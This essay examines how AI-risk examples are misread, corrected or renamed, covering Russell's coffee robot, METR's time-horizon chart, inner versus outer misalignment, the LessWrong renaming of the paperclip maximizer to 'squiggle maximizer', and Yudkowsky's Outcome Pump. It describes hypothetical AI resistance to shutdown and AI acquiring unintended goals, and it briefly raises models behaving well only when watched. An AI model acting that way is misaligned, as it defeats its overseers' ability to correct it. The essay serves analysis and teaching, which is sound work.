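# What to do when an AI risk example is widely misread: correcting, renaming, replacing or keeping it

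## What is a misread example, and what can be done about it?

Arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence often rest on short examples, such as a thought experiment, a parable, a test result or an incident in the news. People repeat the example without the original argument. Some examples have become famous in versions that support a different claim from the original, or that describe something that never happened. Anyone considering such an example has to decide whether to correct it, rename it, replace it with another, make the argument without a story, or keep it as it is.

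The lesson people take from an example can change within a single conversation, as it did in a 2019 exchange about AI risk. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed a survival instinct or the impulse to dominate that comes with it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered with a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell wrote that the optimal solution includes pressing the button. Nobody gave the robot a survival instinct, but it presses the button because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. In the transcript *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a reply from LeCun's side says that "arguing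 that emotions of survival etc will inevitably lead to dangerous behavior" misses the point, although Russell had argued that the danger requires no such emotions.

LeCun also made an objection that involves no misunderstanding. He said he followed the argument perfectly well but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine are stupid enough to give it an objective with no safeguards. Two weeks after the article appeared, The Next Web (2019) quoted Russell's message, a small mathematical point about an off switch, and told readers it was essentially the paperclip maximizer, a story about the end of the world in which a superintelligence's final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

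### What counts as a misreading

A misreading is a widely circulated version of an example that changes the original's lesson or facts. There has to be an original that someone can check. The popular belief that worries about AI depend on machines having a will to live would probably qualify, but LeCun's one sentence would not by itself.

People also say "misread" when their complaint is something else, such as that the example is old. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, publishes a chart of models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs for the task. In January 2026, METR (2026) reported that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original study. A speaker who quoted the study's original figures that month had read it correctly but needed newer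 ones.

The argument itself may also be bad. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the chart because its programming tasks are contrived and because its results rely on what the article calls a small and biased sample of the authors' peers. A reader who accepts this criticism understands the chart but rejects it. If the criticism is right, the right response is to withdraw or redo the result, since explaining it more clearly would not help.

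Deliberate reinterpretation differs from misreading because the speaker knows the literal meaning and openly proposes a new one. Late in the 2019 thread, for example, Zador suggested that "killer robots" might serve as a metaphor for the whole set of frightening outcomes from AI. This would become a misreading only if later readers thought the original speakers had meant his metaphor.

True misreadings come in three kinds. People can keep the story but change its lesson, as when they retell an example about a robot with no survival instinct as a warning about survival instincts. They can also report a hypothetical as a real event. In 2023, news outlets reported that a US Air Force drone had killed its operator in a simulation, but the officer who described it later said it was a thought experiment. Finally, people can repeat a real test result without its conditions. Some retellings of how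 GPT-4 got a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, for example, leave out the help researchers gave it.

METR's chart is a current example of a result that people repeat without many of its conditions. One of the study's main authors wrote the January 2026 post because he kept seeing misinterpretations. He explained that a time horizon is the amount of human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, not the length of time it can work independently. The AI usually finishes much faster than the human would. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The tasks were mostly software and research, and horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. A horizon of some number of hours also does not mean that people can hand over every shorter task, since some work is worth automating only at a success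 rate of 98% or more.

Social media posts left out most of these limits. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus observed that METR never claimed its findings held for tasks in general, and that none of the tweets he had seen considered that a graph about software might not extend to the rest of cognition. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes misreadings by both optimists, who cite the chart as proof that human-level AI is close, and worriers, who cite it as proof that the apocalypse is close. The chart measures neither the number of jobs AI can displace nor the likelihood of an AI takeover. Sydney Von Arx, a METR staff member, has complained that people read too much into it, and the journalist Derek Thompson repeats the remark at the start of his list of myths about the chart.

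### Outer misalignment, inner misalignment and orthogonality

Whether a retelling has changed an example's lesson often depends on where the AI's bad goal is supposed to come from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls AI systems misaligned when their goals conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. This definition covers two quite different failures, which *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave their usual names.

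In outer misalignment, the goal that people specify for an AI differs from what they want. Similarly, if a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they close, the staff will hang up on difficult customers. They are doing what the pay scheme rewards, so the fault lies in the scheme.

In inner misalignment, training gives an AI a goal other than the one people specified. Something similar can happen to a new shop assistant who is told, correctly, that the job is to treat customers well, and whose manager is always in the room to praise them for it. The assistant may come to want the manager's approval instead, and nobody can tell the difference until the manager is away.

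Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the same thing with a maze. An agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door it meets in training happens to be red. Reaching a door and reaching something red therefore earn identical rewards, so an agent with either goal could perform well in training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may head for the doors or, just as competently, for the red objects. Their definition of the inner problem covers only trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective, which they call mesa-optimizers. Later writers use the term more loosely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) relates inner misalignment to any case in which an AI learns a goal that looks right during training but proves wrong afterwards, such as a game-playing agent that should have learned to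 collect a coin but instead learned to go to the end of the level.

Outer and inner misalignment can occur in the same system, but they have different remedies. More careful wording is a remedy for outer misalignment but offers no protection against inner misalignment, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* stresses can occur even when people specify the goal perfectly. A listener who mistakes a story about inner misalignment for one about careless instructions will therefore draw the wrong conclusion about how to prevent it.

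The orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that high intelligence can go together with almost any goal. A first-rate chess player can try to win, or can try to let a nephew win without the nephew noticing, and losing convincingly takes at least as much skill. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to produce. It is compatible with LeCun and Zador's line that intelligence does not generate a drive for domination "any more than horns do", and it also implies that intelligence does not generate kindness. They disagreed with Russell about a separate idea, instrumental convergence, which holds that very different goals give a machine the same reasons to stay switched on and to gain power.

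### Why popular terms lose their definitions

In 2006 the software author Martin Fowler described how someone coins a term, often with a good definition, and the definition then weakens as the wider community spreads the term. He called this "semantic diffusion" and compared it to the game of telephone. Popular terms are affected most because they pass through more people, which leaves more room for error.

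Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, came across Fowler's essay in March 2025 while complaining about the phrase "vibe coding". Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had coined the phrase on 6 February for a way of programming with AI in which you "forget that the code even exists". Less than seven weeks later, Willison was repeatedly seeing people apply it to any code that a language model had written. He blamed people who had not read to the end of Karpathy's post, and published several corrections. That autumn Collins made "vibe coding" its word of the year. The dictionary defined it broadly, as software development that uses AI to turn natural language into computer code (The Jordan Times, *'Vibe coding' named word of the year by Collins dictionary*, 2025).

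Willison has since added his own explanation in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025), where he says that people who hear a new term guess its meaning instead of looking for the original definition, and stop at the obvious guess if there is one. He had coined "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases that works because a program combines trusted instructions with untrusted input. Listeners who had never heard of SQL injection thought the phrase meant putting a bad prompt into a chatbot, which is a different attack called jailbreaking. Willison wrote a post to explain the difference, but he reports that nobody read it.

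In Fowler's account, meaning drifts over many slightly wrong retellings, as in a game of telephone. Willison thinks people can guess the wrong meaning the first time they hear a term, which is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to fix an example by policing how others repeat it. Both men write about jargon, whereas a listener can retell a story's plot accurately and still guess wrong about its point. But people probably guess at the point of a story just as easily, since anyone who has seen *The Terminator* already has a meaning in mind for a robot that fights its own off switch.

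Diffusion sometimes reverses. *Semantic Diffusion* (2026), a programmer's post about Fowler's essay, reports that Fowler was optimistic because "object-oriented" and "patterns" had gone through the same thing and recovered. Willison saw the word "agent" recover too. He had once collected 211 definitions of it from Twitter users, which an AI model sorted into 13 groups. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), he concluded that people who build with language models now mostly use the word to mean a model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. He still expected to hear other people use it for travel agents and replacements for human staff.

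### Five responses

Someone who finds that an example has gone wrong in one of these ways has five options, some of which can be combined. The options differ in how much control over the example they require and which listeners they can reach.

Annotation means adding a correcting note to the example's source while leaving the example in place. Hubinger and colleagues did this in advance. In a paragraph headed "Possible misunderstanding", they warned that a mesa-optimizer is not a little agent living inside the network, and in a footnote they said that they did not expect their analogy with biological evolution to live up to intense scrutiny. METR's list of limitations is a similar note, written after the misreadings had spread. Annotators need control of the source, or at least of a page that people consult, and the note reaches people who look there. Someone who heard the example from a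 friend will see the note only if the friend passes it on too.

Renaming gives the example a new label meant to block the misreading. Hubinger and colleagues did this too, proposing "mesa-optimization" in place of the earlier term "optimization daemons", which was potentially misleading and made the thing sound human. How to choose the label is less obvious. Willison welcomed "context engineering" as a successor to "prompt engineering" because he thought people would guess a meaning close to the right one. For "the lethal trifecta", his name for a dangerous combination of three features in AI agents, he instead chose a phrase whose meaning nobody could guess, hoping people would look it up. Either kind of label depends on other people adopting it, since nobody controls a popular name. The new label mostly reaches people who haven't yet seen the example, and the old one remains in everything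 already published.

Replacement uses a different example for the same lesson. Russell did this during the 2019 argument. LeCun had said that only a very stupid designer would put the wrong objective into a powerful machine, and then mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clickthroughs several years earlier. Russell then used Facebook instead of the coffee robot. He said its owners had given a very powerful system, connected to billions of people, the wrong objective and had to change it. A speaker can switch examples without anyone's permission, but the switch reaches only that speaker's audience and relies on them not taking the new example as a restatement of the old one.

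Retiring an example means no longer using it, and a speaker who does so without a replacement is left with an abstract argument, which has premises and a conclusion but no story. The coffee robot example would become roughly the claim that if an agent maximizes expected reward and can earn none once it is off, it will take an available action that makes shutdown less likely whenever that action gives up less reward than it protects. The speaker chooses all the wording, though a journalist may later add an illustration. Retiring the example this way assumes that the story caused the trouble and that the audience will follow the reasoning without one.

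Retention means continuing to use the example while knowing that many people misread it. Karpathy did something close to this in his answer to Willison. He liked the post, said that definitions would take time to settle, and kept using "vibe coding" in his own way. Fowler (2018), in *The State of Agile Software in 2018*, defended a more combative version. Companies had adopted the word "agile" for practices that violated its principles, and some of his colleagues wanted a new word. Fowler thought a new word would not solve the underlying problem, so he proposed keeping the label and continuing to explain what it stood for. That still requires an audience willing to listen. Retention without correction requires no control over the example and reaches everyone who already knows it, but it assumes that even the distorted version leaves them with something true.

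## What did renaming the paperclip maximizer achieve?

The paperclip maximizer is probably the most famous example in arguments about AI risk, and people close to its source have tried to rename it. Editors at LessWrong, a web forum where many of those arguments took shape, changed the title of the forum's reference page on the example from "Paperclip Maximizer" to "Squiggle Maximizer". Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI risk researcher who founded the forum, had complained that most people took the wrong lesson from the paperclips. But the two earliest known texts on the example, both from 2003, match his account of the right lesson less closely than the renamed page suggests.

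### Two texts from 2003

The earliest known mention of the paperclips is in a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the extropians list, a mailing list for people interested in radical future technology. A certain class of hostile AIs disturbed him because he expected them to have none of the qualities under discussion, only "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this goal seems extremely stupid to people only because they judge it with their full moral outlook. This is the idea behind the orthogonality thesis. He didn't say how an AI would come to have such a goal, whether because someone ordered it to make paperclips or because training it to do something else produced the goal by accident.

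Bostrom used paperclips twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). They first appear in a list of ways a superintelligence might differ from a person. Bostrom thought it perfectly possible for a superintelligence to have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and to resist any attempt to change it. Like Yudkowsky, he didn't say at this point where the goal came from.

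Later in the paper, in a passage on the risks of developing superintelligence, Bostrom described a case in which "a well-meaning team of programmers make a big mistake" in designing an AI's goal system. The resulting AI turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. He then described a subtler failure, in which the AI creates a world that looks desirable now but has lost things essential to human flourishing. He concluded that people should be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence, because they might get it. Throughout the paper he assumed that the designers specify the AI's original motivations, and he recommended that they give it an explicit top goal. The fault therefore seems to lie in what the designers put into the AI, which would now be called outer misalignment, although he never wrote that they wanted paperclips or asked for them.

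It isn't clear who thought of the paperclips first. A LessWrong user had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, search the archives. Claude reported that Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that began on 28 July 2003, and that the paper appeared on his website between 29 July and 5 August. Yudkowsky's message is almost five months older, but Bostrom must have written the paper before the conference, so they may have been writing at about the same time. The paper cites two of Yudkowsky's works but doesn't credit anyone for the paperclips.

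Yudkowsky believes he wrote a still earlier message, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. As he remembered it, the email was about losing control of an AI's utility function, the rule the AI uses to score outcomes. The most efficient way to satisfy the function turned out to be making tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. There is no public sign that anyone found the email. Claude found no mention of paperclips before March 2003 on either the extropians list or SL4, a list Yudkowsky founded in 2000.

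That search was incomplete, however. Claude dated the first discussion of paperclips on SL4 to June 2004, but Yudkowsky mentioned "making lots of paperclips" in February 2004, in his message *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*. The search could have missed older messages too.

### What Yudkowsky later said he had meant

In February 2018 Yudkowsky said on Sam Harris's podcast that, as far as he knew, the paperclips were his idea. That December he wrote on Twitter that the original concept was an "utter alignment failure" that leaves a superintelligence with a utility function that seems "randomly-rolled" to people. In this scenario, tiny molecular structures that resemble paperclips happen to give it the most utility per gram.

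He has also compared the two versions in a passage that a LessWrong user quoted. In the version he calls original, handing the future to just any superintelligence is a problem because people might consider the outcome it ranks highest almost worthless, however broad-minded they were about what has value. In the "misunderstood and widespread" version, the first general AI appears in a paperclip factory instead of a research lab, and because AIs mechanically carry out orders, it does what the humans had in mind, "but too much ...". The user thought that varying the example would have made the misunderstanding less likely.

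Yudkowsky complained again on 27 October 2022, this time using the term inner alignment. In the exchange that followed, he called the usual interpretation "exactly the misunderstanding I'm complaining about" and its lesson "false and not valuable".

The following January, a LessWrong user asked how the usual version could be wrong when it seemed to be everywhere. The user had seen it in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in the popular blog Wait But Why's introduction to AI risk, and in Rob Miles's videos, which used stamps instead of paperclips. Someone else asked why Yudkowsky had waited a decade to object to a metaphor that almost everyone misinterpreted. He had already objected in 2018, but apparently even people who read his forum hadn't noticed.

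One reason may be that Yudkowsky kept using literal paperclips himself. Econlib (2016) published his reply to the economist Bryan Caplan, who had listed unfriendly AI among the disasters he thought unlikely. Yudkowsky argued that a paperclip maximizer doesn't hate you, but you are made of atoms it could use, so letting you live would leave it with fewer paperclips. He was illustrating instrumental convergence, which applies regardless of where the AI's goal came from, so he didn't need to mention training or molecules. Readers therefore had no reason to think he meant anything but ordinary paperclips.

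The reference page *Paperclip maximizer*, by Yudkowsky and others, defines the example mathematically. The AI's utility is proportional to the total number of seconds that all paperclips last, and between two actions it always takes the one from which it expects the larger total. Such an AI won't rewrite its own goal, because an AI with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. It will also seek matter, energy and scientific knowledge, since they all help it make more. The definition doesn't cover how the AI got this utility function, and neither conclusion depends on how it did. In March 2025 the page still had its old title on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical research.

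### Whom does the popular version misread?

One of the replies in January 2023 separated two lessons in the popular version. In the first, people give an AI a stupid goal and the AI carries it out. In the second, an AI will do exactly what people say, so they have to be extremely precise or it will satisfy their words in a way they never wanted. The commenter thought the first lesson wasn't very useful but the second was. Both are about outer misalignment. Yudkowsky's lesson, as the commenter understood it, is that the builders were aiming for some more useful goal and the AI happened to end up with paperclips as its goal instead.

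The second lesson is a fair reading of Bostrom, who blamed a mistake in design and warned people to be careful what they wish for. The first goes beyond his text because it adds an order he never described. By February 2022, Wikipedia's article *Instrumental convergence* included this addition, crediting Bostrom with a scenario about an AI "tasked with manufacturing paperclips".

The added order makes the story much easier to dismiss. LeCun's complaint about stupid designers is reasonable for an AI whose owners told it to make as many paperclips as it could. A commenter in the January 2023 thread similarly said that nobody will build a paperclip maximizer, and worried that people who rightly reject the story will then reject AI risk as a whole. Another pointed out that an AI whose primary goal is paperclips, with no primary goal of obeying people or shutting down when told, is in effect a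 machine designed without an off switch. Yudkowsky's version avoids the complaint about a stupid choice of goal because its designers did not choose paperclips. A critic would instead have to argue that training will reliably produce the goal the designers did choose.

It is harder to say whether the popular version also misreads Yudkowsky. His March 2003 message doesn't mention the source of the goal, so it neither supports nor contradicts the popular story. The message he remembers might settle the matter, but nobody can check it. His memory may be accurate, but the earliest known record of a goal that looks randomly chosen and favours tiny molecules is from 2018, fifteen years after the example first appeared. Until then, people who took the paperclips literally were relying on what he and Bostrom had written.

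The term "inner misalignment" also fits Yudkowsky's account less well than it first appears. It dates from 2019, so nobody could have used it in 2003. His statement of the original meaning is about where the AI's utility function has its maximum, not how the AI acquired the function. Designers who wrote a utility function badly could also end up with one whose maximum is worthless. Perhaps the simplest explanation is that Bostrom and Yudkowsky used paperclips for overlapping purposes, and the public learned Bostrom's version with a factory owner added.

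### Why "squiggles"?

"Paperclip" is a poor name for the idea Yudkowsky described. People make paperclips on purpose, so a listener naturally imagines a company that wanted them. If an AI fills the universe with squiggles, which nobody wants, the listener has to ask how it got that goal, and the answer is that something went wrong in training.

Developers don't write a goal into a modern AI system as Bostrom's programmers did. They adjust the system repeatedly until its behaviour scores well, which can leave it with the wrong goal, as in Hubinger and colleagues' maze. One of the commenters in January 2023 compared this process to evolution, as a very imprecise way to communicate a goal. A superintelligence with a slightly wrong goal could look for whatever in the universe best satisfies it, and that might not resemble anything its developers had rewarded.

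The objects are small for a separate reason. Suppose an AI gets one point for each object of a certain kind. With a fixed amount of matter, it scores the most points by making each object as small as possible. A tonne of metal makes a million paperclips of one gram each. If something weighing a billionth of a gram still counted as a paperclip, the same tonne would make a million billion. Yudkowsky has compared this to people buying cookies that cost a dollar instead of a hundred thousand dollars, because spending more on each cookie would leave them less for everything else. Many utility functions reward large numbers of things in this way, so he considers tiny objects an obvious guess.

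In a discussion on the forum, he said that the squiggles' small size and simplicity were unimportant, and that they could as well be giant mechanical clocks. Nickel squiggles as big as a solar system would support his argument equally well, because they too would be worthless. When someone asked for odds, he said that perhaps one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles. He admitted that he had never considered the question before and that the figure might be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. He added that he wouldn't be shocked if an AI's goals turned out far more complicated than human ones.

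The new name can also mislead, because "squiggle" suggests something small and simple, and Yudkowsky's argument requires neither. One reader on the page's discussion board asked whether every superintelligence with inner misalignment must be a squiggle maximizer or whether these were only one class. Another thought squiggles were a theory of what an AI does after killing all the humans, and asked why anyone considered them a likelier outcome than paperclips. Both readers had reached the page that defines the word and were still unsure what it covered. So even if an odd word like "squiggle" makes people look up the definition, as Willison's reasoning about names whose meaning nobody can guess implies, they may still be unsure what it means.

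### The renamed page

The editors kept the old name in the new title, "Squiggle Maximizer (formerly 'Paperclip maximizer')". The LessWrong entry, also available on GreaterWrong, opens with an AI that maximizes the number of "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles" in the universe. A historical note below the opening sentence gives the old name and the reason people chose paperclips, which was that they were an unlikely goal with little emotional weight. According to the note, many readers thought someone had instructed the AI to make paperclips and that the lesson was about outer misalignment, but Yudkowsky has since said he intended a lesson about inner misalignment.

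The renaming probably happened in late 2022 or early 2023. GreaterWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer*, a copy of the page as of 23 September 2020, has the old title. So does *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a bibliography entry that reproduces the page's text and still credits Bostrom. The latest edit to the renamed page is from 5 April 2023, but it was probably not the renaming itself. The user who made it seems to have been softening some claims elsewhere on the page, for example by changing "don't" to "seem unlikely to" in a statement that human values don't emerge spontaneously in an optimizer. Yudkowsky's tweets of October 2022 would explain the timing of the renaming, though his 2018 tweet could also have prompted the editors.

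The revision history of LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer* also records changes to the account of the example's origin. Before the renaming, the page credited Bostrom with the first description. The editor who introduced the squiggles instead credited "conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom" that took place in about 2003, and stated as fact that the intended lesson was about inner misalignment. A later revision made the note more accurate by attributing this claim about the lesson to Yudkowsky, who "has since stated" it. The same revision credited the first mention to his message on the extropians list, but it introduced a small error. The page now states that he first mentioned a *squiggle* maximizer there, although his message of March 2003 mentions only paperclips.

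Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* keeps most of the old article under the new title, and the old web address still leads to it. The passage on self-improvement describes an AI that becomes more intelligent in order to collect more paperclips. A later paragraph begins with "a paperclipping scenario", and the conclusions open with what "the paperclip maximizer illustrates". The section on why people created the example also uses the old name. It lists two lessons, orthogonality and instrumental convergence, and doesn't mention inner misalignment.

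The old argument still on the page is a bigger problem than the old wording. The editors kept the conclusion that a safe AI would have to be explicitly programmed with human values, or with the ability and goal of inferring them. This is advice for people specifying an AI's goal, so it addresses only outer misalignment. The page also compares the example to an AI that maximizes smiles as a stand-in for human happiness and ends up reconfiguring everyone's face, which most people would call outer misalignment. A reader who skipped the historical note could easily come away with the misreading that the new name was meant to prevent.

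### Objections to the new name

One commenter on the discussion board granted that the new title might be "a handy vector for spreading awareness" of squiggle maximization but thought it made no sense as a renaming. People use "paperclip maximizer" and "squiggle maximizer" for different ideas, and literal paperclip maximization, as people usually understand it, isn't an example of squiggle maximization. The commenter dismissed the appeal to history as "just etymology", since a name that once covered both ideas need not cover both now.

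A second commenter agreed and defended the paperclip story, in which an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole universe into them. The commenter wrote that nobody believes exactly this will happen, but that the story is good for teaching beginners. In a separate discussion of the example's origins, another user called the editing "terrible" because it had attached the new label to old posts and removed the familiar concept from the record. This user accepted that the paperclip example could mislead someone who wanted to teach the squiggle lesson, but thought it also taught other lessons.

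These are good objections to the way the editors made the change. If the popular version is a fair reading of Bostrom, then LessWrong needed separate pages for two ideas. Instead, the editors retitled the one page, which left the idea most people know without a page on the wiki and much of its explanation under a heading that means something else. They could have made the same distinction, and kept the familiar term, by adding a page for squiggles and linking to it from the paperclip page.

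The best defence of the new name, which the first commenter conceded, is that a strange title can prompt people to learn a distinction they would otherwise miss and give those who know it an easy way to raise it. This has happened at least once. A forum author recommended the paperclip maximizer as an "intuition pump" for beginners, starting from an AI given the harmless task of maximizing paperclip production. A commenter replied that this wasn't the original use and that the example "was renamed to squiggle maximizer to clarify that", and pasted in the historical note.

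The author answered that the article already acknowledged this further down, and it did. A later passage explained that the original example was about inner misalignment, in which an AI in training learns a preference for items shaped like paperclips deep in its connection weights. The author still thought the popular version was useful for explaining outer misalignment and left it in. So the renaming gave the commenter a reason to raise the distinction, but the author already understood it and had decided to keep the paperclip example. The commenter also relied on the historical note to explain the difference, so most of the commenter's reply could have been the same if the editors had added the note without changing the title.

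### How many people use it?

Each LessWrong reference page is also a tag and lists the posts that users have filed under it. GreaterWrong's copy of the squiggle page listed 42 posts on 28 April 2026. Fourteen of them were published after 5 April 2023, by which time the new name was certainly in place. Of those fourteen, five have "paperclip" in the title and none has "squiggle". The five include "Non-superintelligent paperclip maximizers are normal" from October 2023 and "Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation" from July 2025.

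The word "paperclip" did become less common in titles, appearing in some form in 20 of the 28 earlier ones (71%) and 36% of the later ones. But many of the earlier posts were light-hearted or were links to something else, such as a Halloween costume or the computer game *Universal Paperclips*, and several of the later ones are general essays on AI risk that mention no example in their titles. The change may therefore reflect what people were writing about, or how freely they applied the tag. The title of the later post with the most votes, "A simple case for extreme inner misalignment", describes the lesson Yudkowsky wanted without using either name.

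Fourteen posts are too few to measure much. If three of the titles had used "squiggle", the share would have been about a fifth. Users decide which posts to tag, so the list may leave out many that discuss the example. Titles are also a strict test of whether the term caught on, since a writer who prefers "squiggle" in the text may still put the more famous word in the title to attract readers. Some people on LessWrong do use the term. One post there on what aliens might be like has a category for "squiggle maximizers", divided into conscious and unconscious ones. An Effective Altruism Forum essay about Yudkowsky's views uses the idea without the word, describing AIs that fill the universe with "tiny-molecular-blahs" and, a few sentences later, with paperclips.

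The count also doesn't measure whether anyone understood the example better. Testing that would require asking readers what the lesson was, either before and after they saw the new page or with one title and then the other. Nobody appears to have done so. The titles show at most that the new name had not displaced the old one three years later, even in a list of posts directly under the new name.

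At least one author accepted Yudkowsky's correction without adopting his new name for the example. In *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, a LessWrong post, John asks a superintelligent AI called Mary for as many paperclips as she can get, and she turns the world and the stars into paperclips. The author objects that this makes Mary sound like an evil genie who would have behaved if John had chosen his words better. In the revised story, John asks for ten paperclips, or for a million dollars and a holiday in Bali. Each time Mary ignores him and makes mountains of paperclips, because some quirk of her design and training data left her wanting them. This version teaches the lesson about inner alignment with paperclips rather than squiggles. The author credits a LessWrong post about Yudkowsky's regret over the original formulation, but doesn't mention the renaming.

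Outside the forum, the old name and the old story have continued together. In *Human extinction from alignment problems*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, david.a.wheeler (2023) described an AI that "is told to make as many paperclips as it can". He worried that computers do what people tell them, not what people mean. He posted the comment on 6 May 2023, a month after the last edit to the renamed page. LessWrong's former wiki was still online in February 2026, and its page *Paperclip maximizer* credits Bostrom and does not mention squiggles.

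In May 2026 TDWI, an organisation that trains people who work with data, published an introduction to the example called *Paperclips and the End of the World*. It attributes the example to Bostrom in 2003 and doesn't mention Yudkowsky or squiggles. It starts with an AI "given a single goal", to maximize the number of paperclips in the world. It avoids the crudest form of the popular version, since it has no factory and explains that the paperclips stand for any objective that sounds reasonable but leaves out part of what people want. One of its comparisons is a simulated robot that was supposed to move forward quickly and did so by growing very tall and falling over. The article presents the problem as whether people can specify what they want precisely enough. Near the end, it also raises the question of how anyone can tell whether a model has only learned to behave well while someone is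 watching. That question is much closer to inner misalignment, but the article doesn't connect it to the paperclips.

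## What happens when an author adds a correcting note?

When LessWrong's editors added a historical note about the paperclips, they also changed the page's title, so it is hard to tell what effect the note had by itself. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a one-paragraph note to the top of a 2007 essay without renaming its example. He and several readers then argued in the comments about what the essay means and whether the note describes it accurately.

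### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines that your elderly mother is inside a burning building. You use a wheelchair and can't go in after her, but you carry an Outcome Pump, a device with a tiny time machine that resets time unless an outcome you have chosen occurs. If you choose heads and flip a coin, you will see heads.

You can also give different outcomes different chances of a reset. Suppose the chance is 99% if a coin lands heads and 1% if it lands tails. Heads then avoids a reset one time in a hundred and tails 99 times in a hundred, so even odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. To get as much as possible of something, you would make a reset less likely the more of it there is.

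The Pump doesn't take instructions in English, so you hold up a photograph of your mother, let the scanners match it to her body, and define the goal as her distance from the centre of the building. The farther away she gets, the less likely a reset becomes. You press Enter, and the gas main explodes, throwing her body high into the air and away from the centre. The Pump is designed to make any future in which you press its Emergency Regret Button extremely unlikely. A burning beam crushes you before you can reach the button.

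You could try again and forbid explosions, but then your mother might fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Yudkowsky says you wanted her to go on living but wished for her to be farther from the building. You also care about her health and her state of mind, and you would rather the family dog survived, though not if that meant she died. He measures the complexity of these preferences by the length of the shortest message that could describe every judgment you would make. That length is finite but large, and he concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A genie is safe only if it shares all your standards, and then you don't need to wish for anything.

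### The note of May 2024

In the note, Yudkowsky objected that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he and his research organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had supposedly once believed it would be very hard to get a superintelligence to understand or predict human values. He called the claim obviously false. The example, he wrote, "is not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all", and he would have used an AI if he had been writing about what AIs can't do. His point was how complex human values are, which matters to a larger argument because it affects how complex a thing people would need to get a superintelligence to want.

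The Pump doesn't understand anything, so the story can't be about how well machines understand people. On Yudkowsky's reading, a machine could know exactly what you wanted and still blow up the building if it had been built only to increase your mother's distance from it. On the reading he rejects, the mother dies because the machine doesn't know that people want their mothers alive, so a chatbot that knows this would be good evidence that the essay was wrong.

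The note doesn't identify anyone who had made the mistake. One possibility is cubefox, a LessWrong user who commented under the essay that it had "not aged well". Cubefox argued that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, already tried to give people what they asked for without misinterpreting them. Yudkowsky answered that he had always expected superintelligences to know everything relevant about human preferences, and that the larger argument was about making them care. Cubefox replied that this distinction was familiar, and that the models both understood what people wanted and did it.

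### What Barnett had argued

Another possible target of the note was Matthew Barnett, who had criticized MIRI seven months earlier in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He began with what he called a rough caricature of a dispute. In it, some people say that *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* made it sound very hard to give an AI common sense, and that GPT-4's common sense should make MIRI more optimistic. MIRI's researchers answer that they only ever expected trouble in getting an AI to care about human values. Barnett agreed that they had never thought understanding was the problem, but he thought their answer left out a different problem that they had also called hard.

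This was the problem of value identification, which means finding an explicit function that rates how good any outcome is by human standards. An AI can understand human values without giving anyone such a function, because it might lie or stay silent. Similarly, an estate agent may know exactly what a house is worth, but a buyer can't use that knowledge unless the agent shares it honestly. A reliable valuation that anyone can look up is much more useful, even if it comes from the same agent.

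Barnett argued that GPT-4 was already close to providing the valuation. It gave reasonable answers to moral questions and usually did what people meant instead of what they literally said. He expected that models would soon be able to judge whether an outcome was good about as reliably as an ordinary person. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that anyone knew how to make a powerful AI pursue the function once they had it.

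He quoted Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, to show that MIRI had expected value identification to be hard. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used an example from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares blamed the flood on an objective that left out other things Mickey cared about. He also treated choosing the objective and getting the machine to pursue it as separate parts of the problem.

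Barnett suspected that MIRI's researchers had expected machines to master language only just before they became dangerously capable, too late for that mastery to help. Some evidence supports this. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised the line that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted such good language abilities so early. So a reader could accept everything in the note about understanding and still think that language models gave MIRI a reason to change its mind.

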